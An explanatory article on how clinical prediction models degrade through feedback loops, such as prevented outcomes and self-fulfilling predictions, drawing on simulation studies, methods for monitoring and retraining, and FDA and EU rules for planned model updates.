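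The new model's estimate was accurate for patients whom the old model's warnings had protected, but using it to decide who needs protection was a mistake. Recalibration can cause the same harm, because a hospital that sees 10 bad outcomes where the model predicted 40 may conclude that its predicted risks are too high and lower them all.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this change in the recorded outcome a label inversion. They simulated it with models that predict death in intensive care from vital signs, laboratory results and basic patient details, not text. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on each and simulated its use in the next. They then changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals and retrained.

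In the mildest case, the warnings prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors that the model correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 900 survivors, that means about 657 false alarms instead of 504.

This is a large effect for so few prevented deaths, and simulated neglect may explain some of it. Vaid and colleagues also turned 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly labelled low-risk into deaths, to represent neglect. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would otherwise die, successful warnings would prevent four or five deaths, and neglect would add about four among patients who looked safe. The next model would have to flag many more people who look safe to keep catching 90% of deaths. If the comparison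 case contained no neglect, as its description suggests, the prevented deaths alone would have had a smaller effect.

Models can also interfere with each other. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) describes a simulation in which one model warned of kidney injury before a new model was trained to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the warnings were effective for half of the correctly predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the records. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, although no model had been used to predict death there before. The paper concludes that no single way of updating appears to work in every situation.

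#### Predictions that make themselves true

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a patient who would survive with treatment but whom a model predicts will die. The doctor trusts the model and offers only comfort care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the record. The next model, trained on such records, learns to predict death for more patients of that kind.

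They simulated this on 31,269 Boston intensive care stays, in which about 10% of patients died, again using measurements rather than notes. The initial false alarm rate was 20%. For a logistic regression, it kept rising as the updates accumulated, but the model's AUROC stayed steady because it still ranked patients in nearly the same order. In a separate comparison of random forests, a model that was never updated ended up ranking patients better than one updated with the altered outcomes.

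The team describes this as a worst case. If doctors believed every warning, 180 of every 900 patients who should have survived would die in the first round, and any hospital would notice that. The damage shrank when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same researchers warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it.

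The two loops distort a hospital's monitoring of its model in opposite directions. When a warning prevents an outcome, it counts as a false alarm, as in NYUTron's live run, and makes a good model look bad. When warnings cause outcomes, the recorded recall rises and a harmful model looks better. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest treating a sudden rise in recall after deployment as a possible sign of a loop.

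A model that uses notes may be vulnerable in another way, which neither simulation covers. Doctors write things like "sepsis alert, antibiotics started", so the next model's input can include the previous model's warnings.

#### Outcomes without the warning

The simplest remedy is to record which patients received a warning and what staff did about it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Akhil Vaid, who led the simulation, urging health systems to do this promptly. Developers can then give the next model this information as an input or drop the treated patients from its training data. In the retraining simulation, these measures mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve but not the specificity.

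Dropping treated patients removes mostly the sickest, whose data are most needed for training. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the old model had flagged worked best in their simulation, but it improved the AUROC even without a feedback loop, so part of the gain may be peculiar to the Boston data. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, discuss the equivalent shortcut in monitoring, judging the model only on untreated patients. Treatment has not altered these patients' outcomes, but they are not typical.

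A hospital could instead withhold the warning at random from a few flagged patients to measure their risk without early treatment. This gives the clearest estimate but raises the most obvious ethical problem. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients a year with the risks in the earlier example, 40% without early treatment and 10% with it. Withholding 5% of the warnings would affect 50 patients, of whom 20 would deteriorate instead of five. With those 15 additional deteriorations, the hospital would still know the untreated risk only to within about 14 percentage points.

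Random withholding is easier to defend before anyone knows whether the warnings help. The Nairobi trial, in which half of the clinicians worked without the tool, relied on that uncertainty. Once a hospital has good evidence that the warnings help, withholding one means knowingly giving some patients worse care to improve a future model. Adam and colleagues reject random decisions on more practical grounds, because clinicians may stop trusting a model that treats two similar patients differently.

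Hospitals can get some of the same information with less risk to patients. Records from a silent run, when staff do not see the model's predictions, show outcomes that the model did not influence, so a hospital should keep them permanently. If it introduces the model ward by ward, it can use the wards still without the model as a comparison until they get it too. It could also withhold warnings only from patients just above the warning threshold, who probably have the least to gain from them, but it would learn nothing new about patients at the highest risk. In each case, staff must remain free to treat a patient whose condition worries them.

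### One update from start to finish

If a hospital has 1,000 discharges a month and a model predicts 110 readmissions among them, chance alone will often move the actual number 10% from the prediction, but seldom more than 20%. The hospital might therefore investigate if the count is more than 20% off in the same direction two months in a row, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred years of monthly checks.

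If recalibration is not enough, the hospital must choose which records to retrain on. It cannot use the latest month, because patients discharged in it may still return. Earlier advice, based on Boston's change of record system in 2008, favoured refitting on the most recent year alone. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, this was among the worst choices when there was a feedback loop, while keeping the original training data slowed the damage. A sensible compromise is to keep the old records, add recent ones and mark every patient the model flagged. The newest complete months should go into the test set rather than the training set, because their patients are most like future ones.

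The candidate model is then tested on two sets of cases. The first is a fixed set that no version has trained on, covering rare diseases, small departments and any other tasks the model performs, and it is used to detect forgetting. The second contains recent cases and shows whether the update has solved the problem. A lower score on the old cases is not always a fault, since a new treatment may have made the old outcomes a poor guide. The hospital should therefore decide before testing which old answers must still hold and how large a drop in score it will accept.

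Next, the candidate model runs silently beside the current one. Three months, plus one for follow-up, would give about 330 readmissions. That is enough to check the overall level of predicted risk and to detect a large difference in how well the models rank patients, but not a small one. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because when the current model's warnings prevent a readmission, the candidate gets no credit for flagging that patient and no penalty for missing them.

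The hospital can release the new version on one ward first. Each prediction should be labelled with the version of the model, threshold and recalibration that produced it and, for a generative model, the version of the instructions and document library. To be able to roll back to the previous version, the hospital has to keep it in working order, along with its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. The old model may still not run properly if the hospital has changed its diagnosis codes in the meantime. Rolling back leaves the effects of the faulty version in patients' records, but developers can use the version labels to exclude those patients later.

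Frequent updates increase the chance of releasing a worse model. If each update has a 5% chance of passing every test despite being worse, ten updates have about a 40% chance of including at least one such failure. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues for a coordinated mix of preventive, pre-emptive, responsive and reactive maintenance, because each has limitations.

### Approval for changes planned in advance

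In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this for every retraining would be slow. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and is submitted with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

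Under the guidance, the plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The plan must also specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether every hospital gets the same version or each gets its own.

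Under an FDA-authorised change plan, a manufacturer could retrain a sepsis model on recent data from each hospital and release only the versions that meet the agreed recall and precision. The plan could not cover a change of purpose, because the device must stay within its intended use. Software that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device needs no such authorisation. A product built on another company's general-purpose model is harder to cover, because the product's maker may not control when or how that model changes.

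The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, does not provide for an equivalent plan. For devices that need outside assessment, the manufacturer generally has to submit significant changes to the independent body that certified the device. A hospital that uses software it built itself, under the regulation's lighter rules for in-house devices, must review its experience of clinical use and correct any problems.

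The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the American approach. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider set out in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices, and an exemption under the Act does not remove the manufacturer's duties under the device rules. A company that sells the same model in the US and the EU therefore cannot assume that an update permitted by its American plan is also allowed in Europe.
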